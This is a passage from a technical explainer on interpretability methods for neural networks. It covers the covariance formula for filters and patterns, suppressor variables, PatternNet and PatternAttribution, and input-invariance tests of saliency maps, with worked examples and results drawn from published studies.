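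If the distractor instead stays at (1, 1) and the signal rotates, the weights change only in length and sign. For example, a signal direction of (0, 1) gives w = (−1, 1), which lies on the same line as before. With two pixels and one distractor, the distractor alone determines this line. When pixels outnumber distractors by more than one, the conditions no longer fix the line completely, so Kindermans and colleagues claim only that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights.

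Even a well-trained model can have such weights. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different averages on channel 1 but the same average on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best possible classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

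### The covariance formula

The weights form what Haufe and colleagues call a backward model, which computes the output from the data. To find the signal one needs the corresponding forward model, which describes how the data vary with the output:

x = a·y + ε

Here y is the model's output wᵀx, and ε is whatever remains of the data. The remainder has to be uncorrelated with y, since otherwise it would still contain part of the signal. Taking the covariance of both sides with y gives cov[x, y] = a·var(y) + 0, and therefore

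a = cov[x, y] / var(y)

Each entry of a is the slope of a line fitted to that pixel's values against the output. In the table of four cases, the covariance with y is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1 for pixel 1 and (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0 for pixel 2, and the variance of y is 1. The formula therefore returns a = (1, 0), the true signal direction. It also returns the true direction for every angle in the second table, because e is uncorrelated with y and drops out of the covariance.

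Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels, in which the distractor was six times as strong as the signal. They measured how strongly each set of weights or patterns correlated with the true signal pattern. Patterns scored between 0.96 and 0.99, while the weights of a classifier without regularisation scored 0.44. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, raised this to 0.65 or 0.76 depending on the penalty. All the classifiers had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor, and these weights recurred from one data set to the next, so they would have passed a significance test.

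A recording from a real person gave similar results. Haufe and colleagues analysed the EEG of someone sitting with closed eyes and extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a strong oscillation that appears at rest. If a component comes from one small area of the brain, we can predict from the physics of the head how its voltage should spread across the scalp. This prediction correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56. This is good evidence that the patterns reflect real sources, because the prediction comes from physics and not from the statistics that produced the patterns.

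### When filter and pattern coincide

If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the formula becomes a = Σw / var(y). The pattern therefore points in the same direction as the filter if multiplying by Σ only changes the length of w. This happens when the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If they are uncorrelated but have different variances, the entries of the pattern have the same signs and zeros as those of the filter, but their relative sizes differ.

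The weights point along the signal in two simple cases. In the first, the distractor is orthogonal to the signal, as at 90° in the table above, so weights along the signal already cancel it. In the second, there is no structured distractor, only independent noise of equal strength in every pixel. No choice of weights can cancel this noise, so the model can only limit its effect by averaging over pixels and keeping the weights small, and the smallest w for which wᵀa_s = 1 points along the signal.

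Photographs rarely fit either case, because lighting and shadow change many neighbouring pixels together. Kindermans and colleagues also argue that successive layers make a network insensitive to more and more irrelevant changes by cancelling distractors.

### What the signal methods return for a linear model

A linear model has no ReLUs or pooling, so the special rules of DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation do not apply. Both methods return the gradient w, except that DeConvNet scales it by the output. In the two-pixel example, both maps are (1, −1) when the output is 1. They mark pixel 2 as strongly as pixel 1, although the signal for the input (2, 1) is (1, 0).

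The vector (1, −1) is a correct gradient map, because raising pixel 2 by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, but it does not show the signal.

Kindermans and colleagues find this failure concerning because they think explanation methods for deep networks should also work reliably on linear models. It does not prove that the methods fail on deep networks, since DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation were designed for networks with ReLUs. But their rules at the ReLUs only decide which neurons contribute to the map, and each neuron still contributes its filter. The failure therefore carries over to any deep network whose filters differ from their patterns. Kindermans and colleagues went on to measure, neuron by neuron, how much filters and patterns differ in a trained network.

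### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like pixel 2 a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction because it is related to another, informative input. In the four cases, y can be either 1 or −1 when pixel 1 is 0, and pixel 2 shows which. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as collider bias, an association that appears between two independent causes once their common effect is known. Here the causes are y and e, and their common effect is pixel 1.

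Suppressors are easy to find outside toy examples. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. In photographs, lighting and weather can be suppressors. Head movement is a common suppressor in brain imaging, and *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health scores in the ABCD study* gives this example to explain why it uses Haufe's formula.

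Unlike a suppressor, a confounder is statistically associated with the target. If most training photographs of horses carry a photographer's watermark, a classifier can use the watermark to predict "horse", and will fail on horses without one. But a watermark could also act as a suppressor, and *Feature salience* points out that "correcting" a model that uses it this way might make the model worse for no good reason. A saliency map that marks the watermark does not show which case applies.

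### Should a map mark a suppressor?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, require that an input count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, so a method that marks a suppressor as important is in error. By this standard, the gradient fails on a two-input problem much like the one above, and the covariance formula passes. The 2024 paper by Haufe and colleagues lists LRP, Integrated Gradients and most other popular methods among those that fail.

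Their main reason is how people use the maps. A doctor who sees a map mark tissue unrelated to the disease may reject a sound model. A scientist may mistake the marked input for a discovery, or try to change the outcome by changing that input, which cannot work if the two are unrelated. In hiring, a large weight on an applicant's sex looks like discrimination even when the model uses it to remove the influence of sex from another input, so that the output no longer depends on sex.

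One can argue instead that an explanation of a model should mark every input the model uses. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that most saliency methods define importance as influence on the model's decision, not as association with the target. Haufe and colleagues also concede that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses. In the example, deleting pixel 2 by setting its weight to zero raises the average squared error from 0 to 1, while deleting pixel 1 raises it to 2. Wilming and colleagues derived the same kind of result for two common removal tests and took it as a flaw in the tests, but it is at least as natural to take the increase in error as proof that the model needs pixel 2.

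Much of the disagreement is about what "using an input" means. Changing pixel 2 in the image file while holding pixel 1 fixed changes the output. Changing the distractor in the world, such as the heartbeat, changes both pixels at once and leaves the output unchanged. Haufe and colleagues give a similar example to question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor. A programmer who wants to know how the code will respond to an altered file needs the result of changing the pixel, while a doctor who wants to know what in the patient led to the diagnosis needs the result of changing the distractor.

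The covariance formula can also mark an input that the model does not use. Suppose a badly trained model has weights (1, 0), so its output is pixel 1. Pixel 2 has no effect on this output but is correlated with it through the distractor, so the formula gives a = (1, 0.5). This is a serious limitation for anyone debugging a poor model. Haufe and colleagues warned in 2013 that noise left in the output will show up in the pattern, and advised checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its patterns.

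For a linear model fitted by least squares, they also proved that the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with the target itself. Anyone can compute this covariance from the labelled data without training a model, so in this case the pattern describes the task and adds little information about the model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, insist on using the model's output in the formula instead of the label, because a pattern computed from the label would explain the task and not the model. The choice matters when the model is inaccurate or non-linear.

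Requiring each input to be associated with the target on its own can also exclude inputs that matter. *cc-Shapley* also treats suppressors as a problem, but points out that a model can depend on a combination of inputs even when none of them is informative alone. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the label is the sign of s₁·s₂. None of the three is associated with the label on its own, so the requirement, taken literally, would rule out marking any of them, including the two that contain the signal.

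PatternLocal applies the covariance formula to a linear approximation of the model around one input at a time. In a simulation, it assigned importance to x₁ and x₂ and almost none to x₃, while the gradient gave x₃ substantial importance. The neighbourhood around the input has to be wide enough to preserve the correlations in the data. In a very small neighbourhood, the features are nearly uncorrelated and vary equally, so the pattern reduces to the gradient.

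The dispute has a fairly clear answer for DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation. They are meant to show the signal, and a suppressor contains none, so marking it is an error by that standard. Attribution methods are harder to judge. For the input (2, 1), Gradient times Input gives (2, −1), and multiplying the filter by the signal gives (1, 0). Both add up to the output of 1, so completeness is no reason to prefer either one.

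## How PatternNet and PatternAttribution learn the signal from data

The covariance formula finds the signal for one linear model. In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues extended it to every neuron of a deep network. Their method PatternNet visualizes the signal, and its companion PatternAttribution divides the score among the pixels.

The weights and the output place only one condition on an estimate ŝ of the signal, wᵀŝ = y. For any vector u with wᵀu ≠ 0, the estimate ŝ = u·y / (wᵀu) satisfies this condition. In the two-pixel example, where w = (1, −1), so does (c·y, (c − 1)·y) for any number c. Each direction of u gives another possible backward rule of the DeConvNet type, so there are infinitely many such rules, and the weights provide no basis for choosing among them.

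### Measuring what an estimate leaves behind

Kindermans and colleagues therefore added a second condition. Subtracting ŝ from x leaves a residual, which ought to be the distractor and should contain no information about y. Their measure ρ checks this for an estimator S, meaning a rule that turns an input x into an estimate of its signal:

ρ(S) = 1 − maxᵥ corr(wᵀx, vᵀ(x − S(x)))

Here v is a set of weights used to predict the output from the residual. Because of the maximum, ρ uses the best v, which ordinary least-squares regression can find. If no weighted sum of the residual correlates with the output, ρ is 1. The better the residual predicts the output, the closer ρ comes to 0.

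For the two-pixel estimates above, the residual is (1 − c)·y + e in both pixels. Suppose y and e are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With c = 1, the residual is e and ρ is 1. With c = 0.5, some of y remains and ρ falls to about 0.55, and with c = 0 it is about 0.29. ρ is therefore highest at c = 1, which gives the true signal (y, 0).

### Three estimators on one input

Older methods also rely on signal estimators, though the papers that introduced them did not describe them that way. In the two-pixel example, y = 0.5 and e = 2 give the input x = (2.5, 2). The true signal is (0.5, 0) and the distractor is (2, 2).

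| Estimator | Formula | Estimated signal | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | x | (2.5, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Filter-based | w·y / (wᵀw) | (0.25, −0.25) | (2.25, 2.25) |
| Linear | a·y, with a = cov[x, y] / var(y) | (0.5, 0) | (2, 2) |

All three estimates give 0.5 when multiplied by the weights, but only the linear estimator recovers the signal.

The identity estimator underlies Gradient times Input and the basic LRP rule, which for this input give the attribution w ⊙ x = (2.5, −2). Of this, (0.5, 0) comes from the signal and (2, −2) from the distractor. The two distractor terms cancel in the forward pass because the neuron adds them, but an attribution map shows them separately. Kindermans and colleagues say these terms make LRP maps look noisy.

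The filter-based estimator expresses the implicit assumption of DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, that the signal varies in the direction of the weights.

### An objection to the measure

A weakness of ρ is that it gives a good score to the identity estimator, which returns the whole input image as the signal. The residual is always zero, so there is no correlation to lower the score. The 2017 comparison of ρ values leaves this estimator out.

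Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018) generalized the objection in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*. They considered the artificial estimator S_m(x) = s + m·d, which returns the true signal plus m times the distractor. With m = 10, the estimate for the sample input is (20.5, 20). This is far from the true signal (0.5, 0), but the weights cancel the distractor and still return 0.5. The residual is −9 times the distractor and contains no information about y, so ρ takes its maximum value of 1.

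To repair the measure, Harbecke and colleagues proposed adding a term for how well the estimate itself predicts the output:

ρ′(S) = maxᵥ₁ corr(wᵀx, v₁ᵀS(x)) − maxᵥ₂ corr(wᵀx, v₂ᵀ(x − S(x)))

They left it to others to test estimators with this version, but the change does not solve the problem they raised. Every valid estimate satisfies wᵀS(x) = y, so choosing v₁ = w makes the first correlation exactly 1. Therefore, ρ′ equals ρ for all valid estimators, and S_m still gets a perfect score.

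The objection weakens the case for PatternNet much less than the case for ρ as a general test. The linear estimator always has the form a·y, a fixed pattern multiplied by the output, so its estimate cannot include a distractor that varies independently of y. Among estimators of this form, only a = cov[x, y] / var(y) makes the residual uncorrelated with the output. ρ is therefore a fair measure for comparing the linear estimator with the filter-based one or with random directions, but it cannot show that any of them is better than the identity estimator.

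### Why a ReLU needs two patterns

A ReLU sets every negative output to zero, so how negative an output is doesn't affect training. The weights only need to cancel the distractors that occur when the neuron is active, and the distractors may be different when it is inactive. A single pattern fitted to all the inputs mixes the two cases.

Suppose a neuron computes x₁ − x₂, and the data are four equally common inputs, (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). The outputs are 1, 2, −1 and −2. Only the first two inputs activate the neuron, and only pixel 1 varies between them. The linear estimator uses all four inputs and finds the pattern (0.5, −0.5), so its signal for the input (2, 0) is (1, −1). This signal assigns −1 to pixel 2, which is zero whenever the neuron is active. The residual is (1, 1) for (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) for (1, 0), so among active inputs it is proportional to the output.

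The two-component estimator uses a pattern a₊ when y is positive and another, a₋, when it is not. Write E₊ for an average over the inputs with positive y, and E for an average over all inputs. Then

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]·E[y])

and the formula for a₋ is the same with averages over the remaining inputs. The denominator is a single number that scales the pattern so that wᵀa₊ = 1. In the example, E[y] is 0 and E₊[xy] is (2.5, 0), which gives a₊ = (1, 0). The signal for (2, 0) is now (2, 0), as it should be. For inactive inputs the pattern is a₋ = (0, −1).

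The formula comes from requiring that the residual have no covariance with the output, which means cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y]. Each side is a weighted sum of a part from active inputs and a part from inactive ones. Only the sums have to be equal, so many pairs of patterns would meet the requirement. Kindermans and colleagues also assumed that the corresponding parts are equal, which gives a unique answer. They needed a₋ because otherwise one could still tell from the residual whether the neuron had fired.

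They also state that the two-component estimator reduces to the linear one when input and output are linearly related. This is true only if the distractor averages zero. In the two-pixel example with y equal to 1 or −1, a distractor strength e that averages 1 gives a₊ = (2, 1) instead of (1, 0). Part of the average active input ends up in the pattern because the formula subtracts the average output over all inputs rather than over the active ones. A constant added to every image can have the same effect, which matters in tests of input invariance.

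### The backward pass

Once the patterns are known, both methods are simple variations on backpropagation:

1. Run training images through the network and collect, for every neuron, the averages that the formula for a₊ requires.
2. Compute a₊ for every neuron. Each pattern depends only on the neuron's own inputs and output, so one layer's patterns do not depend on another's.
3. Run the image to be explained through the network, and keep the forward gates and max-pooling switches.
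4. Start from the chosen neuron's output and go backwards as for the gradient, but replace each weight vector w. PatternNet uses a₊ in its place, and PatternAttribution uses w ⊙ a₊.

Steps 1 and 2 happen once per network, and each new image needs only steps 3 and 4. There is no backward ReLU. Since the forward gates block inactive neurons, a₋ never reaches the map.

In *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, Alber (2019) implements PatternAttribution by inheriting from his PatternNet program and changing only one function, which returns the filters times the patterns instead of the patterns alone. A PatternNet map estimates pixel values, so Alber converts it back into a colour picture, whereas he displays PatternAttribution's contributions as a heat map. He also uses heat maps for DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation because, although they are meant to recover the signal,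 they fail to reproduce the colours.

PatternAttribution comes close to completeness. Since wᵀa₊ = 1, the shares that a neuron passes to its inputs add up to the value it received, and none is assigned to its bias. Some shares may go to neurons in the layer below that are inactive for this image. The gate sets those shares to zero, so the sum of the map can differ from the score.

The procedure is easy to follow in a small network from *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020), which adds a layer to the two-pixel example. A hidden neuron computes 1 − x₁ + x₂, a ReLU turns this into h, and the output is 1 − h. For the data generated in the paper, the hidden neuron's pattern is about (−1, 0) and the output neuron's is −1.

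For the input (2.5, 2), the hidden neuron and the output both equal 0.5. PatternNet multiplies 0.5 by −1 and then by (−1, 0), which gives the true signal, (0.5, 0). PatternAttribution multiplies 0.5 by (−1)·(−1) = 1 and then by (−1, 1) ⊙ (−1, 0) = (1, 0), which also gives (0.5, 0). The gradient is (1, −1), as in the linear model.

The same network shows a weakness of PatternNet and PatternAttribution. For the input (3.5, 2), the hidden neuron computes −0.5, so its gate closes and the output is 1. Nothing passes back through the closed gate, so both methods return (0, 0) even though the output is higher than before. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero reflects the increase, with attributions of about (2.33, −1.33) that add up to 1, but it gives the distractor pixel a nonzero attribution.

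Schwarzenberg and Castle combined PatternAttribution with Integrated Gradients by averaging PatternAttribution's backward pass, instead of the gradient, along the line from baseline to image. With each pass starting from 1, this gives about (2.33, 0). The distractor pixel now gets zero, but pixel 1 gets more than twice the output because the hybrid, like Integrated Gradients, multiplies by the pixel's own value, and pixel 1 contains distractor as well as signal.

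### The experiments of 2017

Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimators on VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They learned the patterns from the first half of ImageNet's training photographs and the readout weights v from the second half. Then they computed ρ for the network's neurons on the 50,000 validation photographs, which they had not used to learn either. They used random directions as a baseline.

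The random directions removed almost none of the correlation between residual and output. The filter-based estimator removed some in the first layer, where filters apparently resemble patterns, but did little better than random directions in higher layers. The linear and two-component estimators removed far more throughout the network. They performed about equally in all but one convolutional layer, but the two-component estimator was clearly better in the fully connected layers.

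The learned patterns succeed partly because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by optimising the same criterion, although the separate data at least rule out overfitting. The filters' failure is more informative because it is direct evidence that most neurons in a trained image network have weights that point away from what activates them, as the linear theory predicts when distractors are strong. This undermines the assumption behind DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation for individual neurons, but it doesn't show how wrong a complete map is, because a map combines many neurons and also depends on the gates.

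Kindermans and colleagues tested complete maps by degrading images. They divided each photograph into patches of 9×9 pixels and ranked the patches by the sum of their attributions. They then replaced the 100 highest-ranked patches, one at a time, with their average colour, which removed about 16 per cent of the photograph. If a map highlights the pixels that matter, the probability of the originally predicted class should fall quickly.

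The two-component estimator, PatternAttribution, produced by far the fastest fall. The identity estimator came next, slightly ahead of the filter-based one. The linear estimator beat only a random order of patches.

Given that last result, a good ρ for single neurons evidently does not guarantee a good map for the network. The linear estimator has a much better ρ than the filter-based one in nearly every layer, but here the order is reversed. The linear estimator does leave considerable correlation in the fully connected layers, and because the backward pass crosses these first, errors there spread to every layer below. But the filters did even worse in the fully connected layers, so these errors cannot fully explain the reversal.

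The degradation test evaluated attributions, not the pictures that PatternNet produces. Kindermans and colleagues assessed those pictures by visual inspection. They showed six randomly chosen photographs and noted that PatternNet recovered something close to the original, including its colours, without an additional ReLU. It is disputed whether close resemblance to the original photograph is desirable in a saliency map.

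Learning the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs, compared with several days for training the network. Computing ρ took longer, about 24 hours per estimator on one GPU, because every neuron needs its own regression. PatternNet can produce a map without computing ρ. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) published the first reference implementation of both methods in *iNNvestigate neural networks!* and reported that it could learn the patterns for ImageNet in less than an hour on one GPU.

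### Later tests on the same network

These results date from 2017 and concern a network from 2014. The degradation test compared PatternAttribution only with other signal estimators in the same framework, not with Guided Backpropagation. Two papers from 2020 made that comparison, again on VGG-16.

Schwarzenberg and Castle removed the 100 highest-ranked patches from each of the 50,000 validation photographs. Their own hybrid method did best. PatternAttribution did better than Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input, but was roughly level with Guided Backpropagation and several methods that average gradients over altered copies of the image. Schwarzenberg and Castle explained the probability after the softmax, while Kindermans and colleagues left the softmax out, so the two sets of curves are not strictly comparable.

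*Restricting the Flow* (2020) used the patterns from the 2017 study and a more demanding score. It removed the patches from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A random ranking scores 0. For photographs in which the object's bounding box covers less than a third of the area, it also counted how many of the highest-rated pixels fell inside the box.

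| Method on VGG-16 | Degradation, 8×8 patches | Degradation, 14×14 patches | Top pixels inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.419 |

Guided Backpropagation did slightly better on degradation, while PatternAttribution did slightly better on the bounding boxes. A new method from the same paper, which adds noise to a layer to find which regions the network needs, scored about 0.58 on degradation and 0.59 on the boxes. The method was tuned on the degradation score, so the boxes are the fairer comparison, and its lead was larger on them.

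The patterns thus correct a real error in the filters, but this gives no clear advantage over Guided Backpropagation, possibly because these tests measure how well a method finds the right region, and forward gates and switches alone may be enough for that. *Restricting the Flow* also notes that both methods tend to highlight edges.

The theory is also limited to networks built from weighted sums followed by ReLUs, max-pooling or a softmax. *Restricting the Flow* reports no PatternAttribution results for ResNet-50, because its implementation did not support connections that skip layers. Alber notes that batch normalisation and layers that merge several inputs may require new backward rules. The division into active and inactive inputs does not apply directly to GELUs.

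### Uses on text and brain recordings

The formula for a₊ is not specific to images. Harbecke and colleagues applied PatternAttribution to a small convolutional network that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.875. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, so they added up the contributions within each word and coloured the word by the total. Word pairs with a clear sentiment stood out, while uninformative pairs contributed little. Highlighted words never appeared alone, probably because each of the network's filters covers two words at a time. The paper shows only a few examples and doesn't compare them with results from other methods, so it shows that the technique can be applied to text but gives little evidence that it is accurate.

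Schwarzenberg, Harbecke and colleagues (2019) put the method to more practical use in *Train, Sort, Explain*. They trained a network on a million examples to tell human from machine translations of German sentences, and used another 100,000 to learn the patterns. The network classified 75 per cent of about 20,000 test examples correctly. The maps suggested that human translations more often split a sentence in two and used "n't" instead of "not", while machine translations more often added a full stop that the source lacked.

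Schwarzenberg and colleagues then counted these habits in the test set, and all three differences were statistically significant. The counts are better evidence than a plausible-looking map because they do not depend on PatternAttribution. The researchers could not explain why the maps also often marked the word before a full stop as typical of the machine.

Researchers have also applied the methods to EEG, where the distinction between filters and patterns had earlier become important. In *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) recorded EEG from 88 young people, 40 of them autistic, as they looked at faces showing one of four emotions. A convolutional network trained for each participant recognised the emotion from the recording with 86 per cent accuracy for the non-autistic participants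 and 93 per cent for the autistic ones, which was more accurate than the participants themselves.

Mayor-Torres and colleagues compared saliency methods by deleting the parts of the recordings that each method rated as most relevant, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy, which should be large for a good method. The best method depended on how much they deleted. They conclude that PatternNet, PatternAttribution and LRP are among the more reliable methods when more than half of the relevant input is deleted, but in their discussion they recommend SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input, because it is the easiest to implement.

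Whitening the EEG recordings before training may have put the pattern methods at a disadvantage. Whitening removes most of the correlation between inputs and equalises their variance. A linear neuron's pattern then points in nearly the same direction as its filter, so patterns had less to correct in the first layer. The study is therefore a weak test of whether patterns help with ordinary EEG data, in which neighbouring electrodes are strongly correlated.

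### Patterns for concepts inside a network

More recent work uses the formula to find the direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept, such as a plaster in a photograph of skin. Researchers usually train a linear classifier to separate activations with and without the concept and take its weights as the direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, point out that these weights are a filter and replace them with the pattern cov[A, t] / var(t), where A denotes the activations and t the concept label. When t is binary, the pattern points along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

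Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into images so that they could compare the same image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on three data sets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, while the weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The first result is less surprising given that the true direction was itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. The second fits the linear theory, in which filters are better for detecting a signal and patterns are better for describing it.

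The choice between the pattern and filter directions matters when deleting a concept from a network's activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that removing the pattern direction prevents any linear readout from recovering the concept. Removing the filter direction disables one linear readout, but another can still recover the concept.

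## Input invariance: the definition, the test and the results

A distractor can be the same in every image. For example, storing pixel values on a scale from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1 lowers every pixel of every image by 1. This shift carries no information about any image, and a network can cancel it with its biases so that its output stays the same. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues tested whether saliency maps also stay the same. Maps from gradients, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet did, but those from several popular attribution methods changed.

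### What the definition requires

Kindermans and colleagues say that a saliency method satisfies input invariance if its maps are as sensitive to a change in the input as the model is. A transformation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged should therefore leave the map unchanged too.

Despite its name, input invariance allows a method's map to depend on the input. Guided Backpropagation passes the 2017 test, but in the small network worked through earlier it gives (4, −4) for the input (2, 1) and (−1, 1) for the input (1, 2). The maps differ because the two inputs open different forward gates.

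The test checks that the map stays the same when the model does, but it omits the other half of the definition, that the map should change when the model does. A method that returned a blank map for every image would pass, and so would an edge detector if the shift is the same at every pixel. Passing therefore rules out one kind of error but is not evidence that a map shows the signal.

Input invariance is also easy to confuse with implementation invariance, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed along with Integrated Gradients. Implementation invariance concerns two networks that compute the same function, whereas the two networks in the shift test compute different functions, because the second expects shifted images. A method can satisfy one without the other. Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance but fails the shift test when its baseline is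 zero, while Guided Backpropagation passes the shift test but violates implementation invariance.

### A shift that the biases cancel

The test uses a trained network, f₁, and an array m of the same size as an image. Adding m to every image x gives the shifted images x + m. The shift is constant in that m is the same for all images, but its values can vary between pixels, so m can be a uniform grey or a drawing.

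The second network, f₂, is a copy of the first with new biases in the first layer. Where a neuron had the bias b, it now has b − wᵀm. For a shifted image, the neuron computes

wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

which is what it computed before. All later layers therefore receive the same values, and f₂(x + m) = f₁(x). This equation holds for every x, including images that differ slightly from the one under study, so the derivatives with respect to the pixels are equal too.

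In the small network, the input is (2, 1), the hidden filters are (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the output weights are 4, −1 and 1. Adding m = (−1, −1) changes the input to (1, 0). The values of wᵀm for the three filters are 0, −2 and 0, so only the second hidden neuron needs a new bias, which is 2.

| | Original network, input (2, 1) | Second network, input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons before the ReLU | 1, 3, −1 | 1, 3, −1 |
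| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (3, −5) | (3, −5) |
| DeConvNet | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |
| Gradient times Input | (6, −5) | (3, 0) |

The shift changes Gradient times Input by (−3, 5), which is the shift multiplied by the gradient. In the map, the second pixel goes from strong evidence against the output to no importance, although the network still responds to it exactly as before.

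The new values add up to 3 instead of 1 because the new bias of 2 reaches the output through a weight of −1 and contributes the remaining −2. The shift has moved part of the total from the pixels to a bias, which the map doesn't show.

### The MNIST experiments

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. Their network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. They trained it for ten passes through the data, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and it reached 98.3 per cent accuracy. They built the second network by changing the biases of the first, without further training, so it has the same accuracy.

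"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" tested three shifts. The first subtracted 1 from every pixel, the second added a checkered pattern, and the third added a hand-drawn cat. For each shift, the two networks' maps were compared by eye.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered pattern | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | same | not reported | not reported |
| Guided Backpropagation | same | not reported | not reported |
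| PatternNet | same | not reported | not reported |
| Gradient times Input | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | same | changed | changed |
| LRP | changed | changed | changed |
| PatternAttribution | same | same | same |

Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. If the baseline is zero, shifting the input changes this difference. The black baseline is an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data set. Subtracting 1 from every pixel in the data set also lowers that value by 1, so the difference stays the same.

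A checkered pattern breaks input invariance because the black baseline has a single value for the whole image. Suppose the shift lowers only the second of two pixels by 1, and the lowest value in the data falls from 0 to −1. The baseline then moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), while the data moves by (0, −1). The difference between the input and the baseline grows by 1 at the first pixel, so the pattern appears in the saliency map.

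LRP divides a neuron's value among its inputs in proportion to wᵢxᵢ. The shift changes xᵢ but not the neuron's output, so the shares change. PatternAttribution instead uses wᵢaᵢ, which does not include the pixel values.

Kindermans and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their saliency maps. Whether it passed always depended on whether the underlying method passed. This is expected because averaging maps that have all changed in the same way does not undo the change.

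The cat was meant to show that someone could choose the explanation in advance. Let ŝ be the map that this person wants for one particular image x, and g the gradient there. In the second network, Gradient times Input gives g ⊙ (x + m), so the required shift is

m = ŝ / g − x

with the division done pixel by pixel. In the small network, g is (3, −5). To get the map (0, 10), one chooses m = (0/3 − 2, 10/(−5) − 1) = (−2, −3). The shifted input is (0, −2), and Gradient times Input gives (0, 10), as desired, while the output remains 1.

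In the MNIST experiment, Kindermans and colleagues limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 at each pixel, so that the digit stayed visible. Without this limit, the map would have shown only the cat. They designed the shift for Gradient times Input, but the cat also appeared in the maps of LRP and of Integrated Gradients with either baseline.

This is a rather limited attack. The attacker has to control both the network's biases and the preparation of the images, and the cat is faintly visible in the shifted image. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that a person looking at the map would notice a cat. They worry more about sound and text, where people cannot easily judge a map by eye and an accidental shift could mislead them in the same way.

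### Why the signal methods pass

A Guided Backpropagation map depends on the image only through the forward gates and any max-pooling switches. The changed biases keep these the same, and the weights don't change, so the map must be the same for any shift, including the checkered pattern and the cat. The experiments did not include DeConvNet, but the same argument applies to it.

The algebra therefore guarantees that the three methods pass, and the experiment mainly confirms that the code was correct. Kindermans and colleagues note that the methods pass only because the second network has the same weights as the first, and that they will fail between networks with different weights, even if these give the same predictions for every input.

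This happens in the small network if we add two hidden neurons with the same filter, (1, 1), and output weights 5 and −5. The two neurons cancel each other for every input, so the network still computes the same function. But Guided Backpropagation discards the −5 and keeps the 5, which adds 5·(1, 1) to its map. The map changes from (4, −4) to (9, 1), and DeConvNet's changes from (3, −3) to (8, 2).

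The stated limit is too broad for the gradient. Adding the two neurons leaves the gradient at (3, −5), because the gradient depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it. The gradient can still differ between two networks if their scores agree only on the images in a data set, or if they only choose the same classes.

Changing the pixel scale usually means training a new network on the rescaled images. Its weights will differ from the original network's because training starts from random values and proceeds differently on different data. The 2017 result therefore does not imply that Guided Backpropagation or PatternNet would give the same map for both networks.

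### PatternNet and re-estimated patterns

PatternNet's invariance also depends on how its patterns are computed. Kindermans and colleagues explain that PatternAttribution passes because its patterns come from the covariance of the data, which compensates for the shift. This explanation holds exactly for the linear pattern, because adding a constant to x does not change its covariance with anything.

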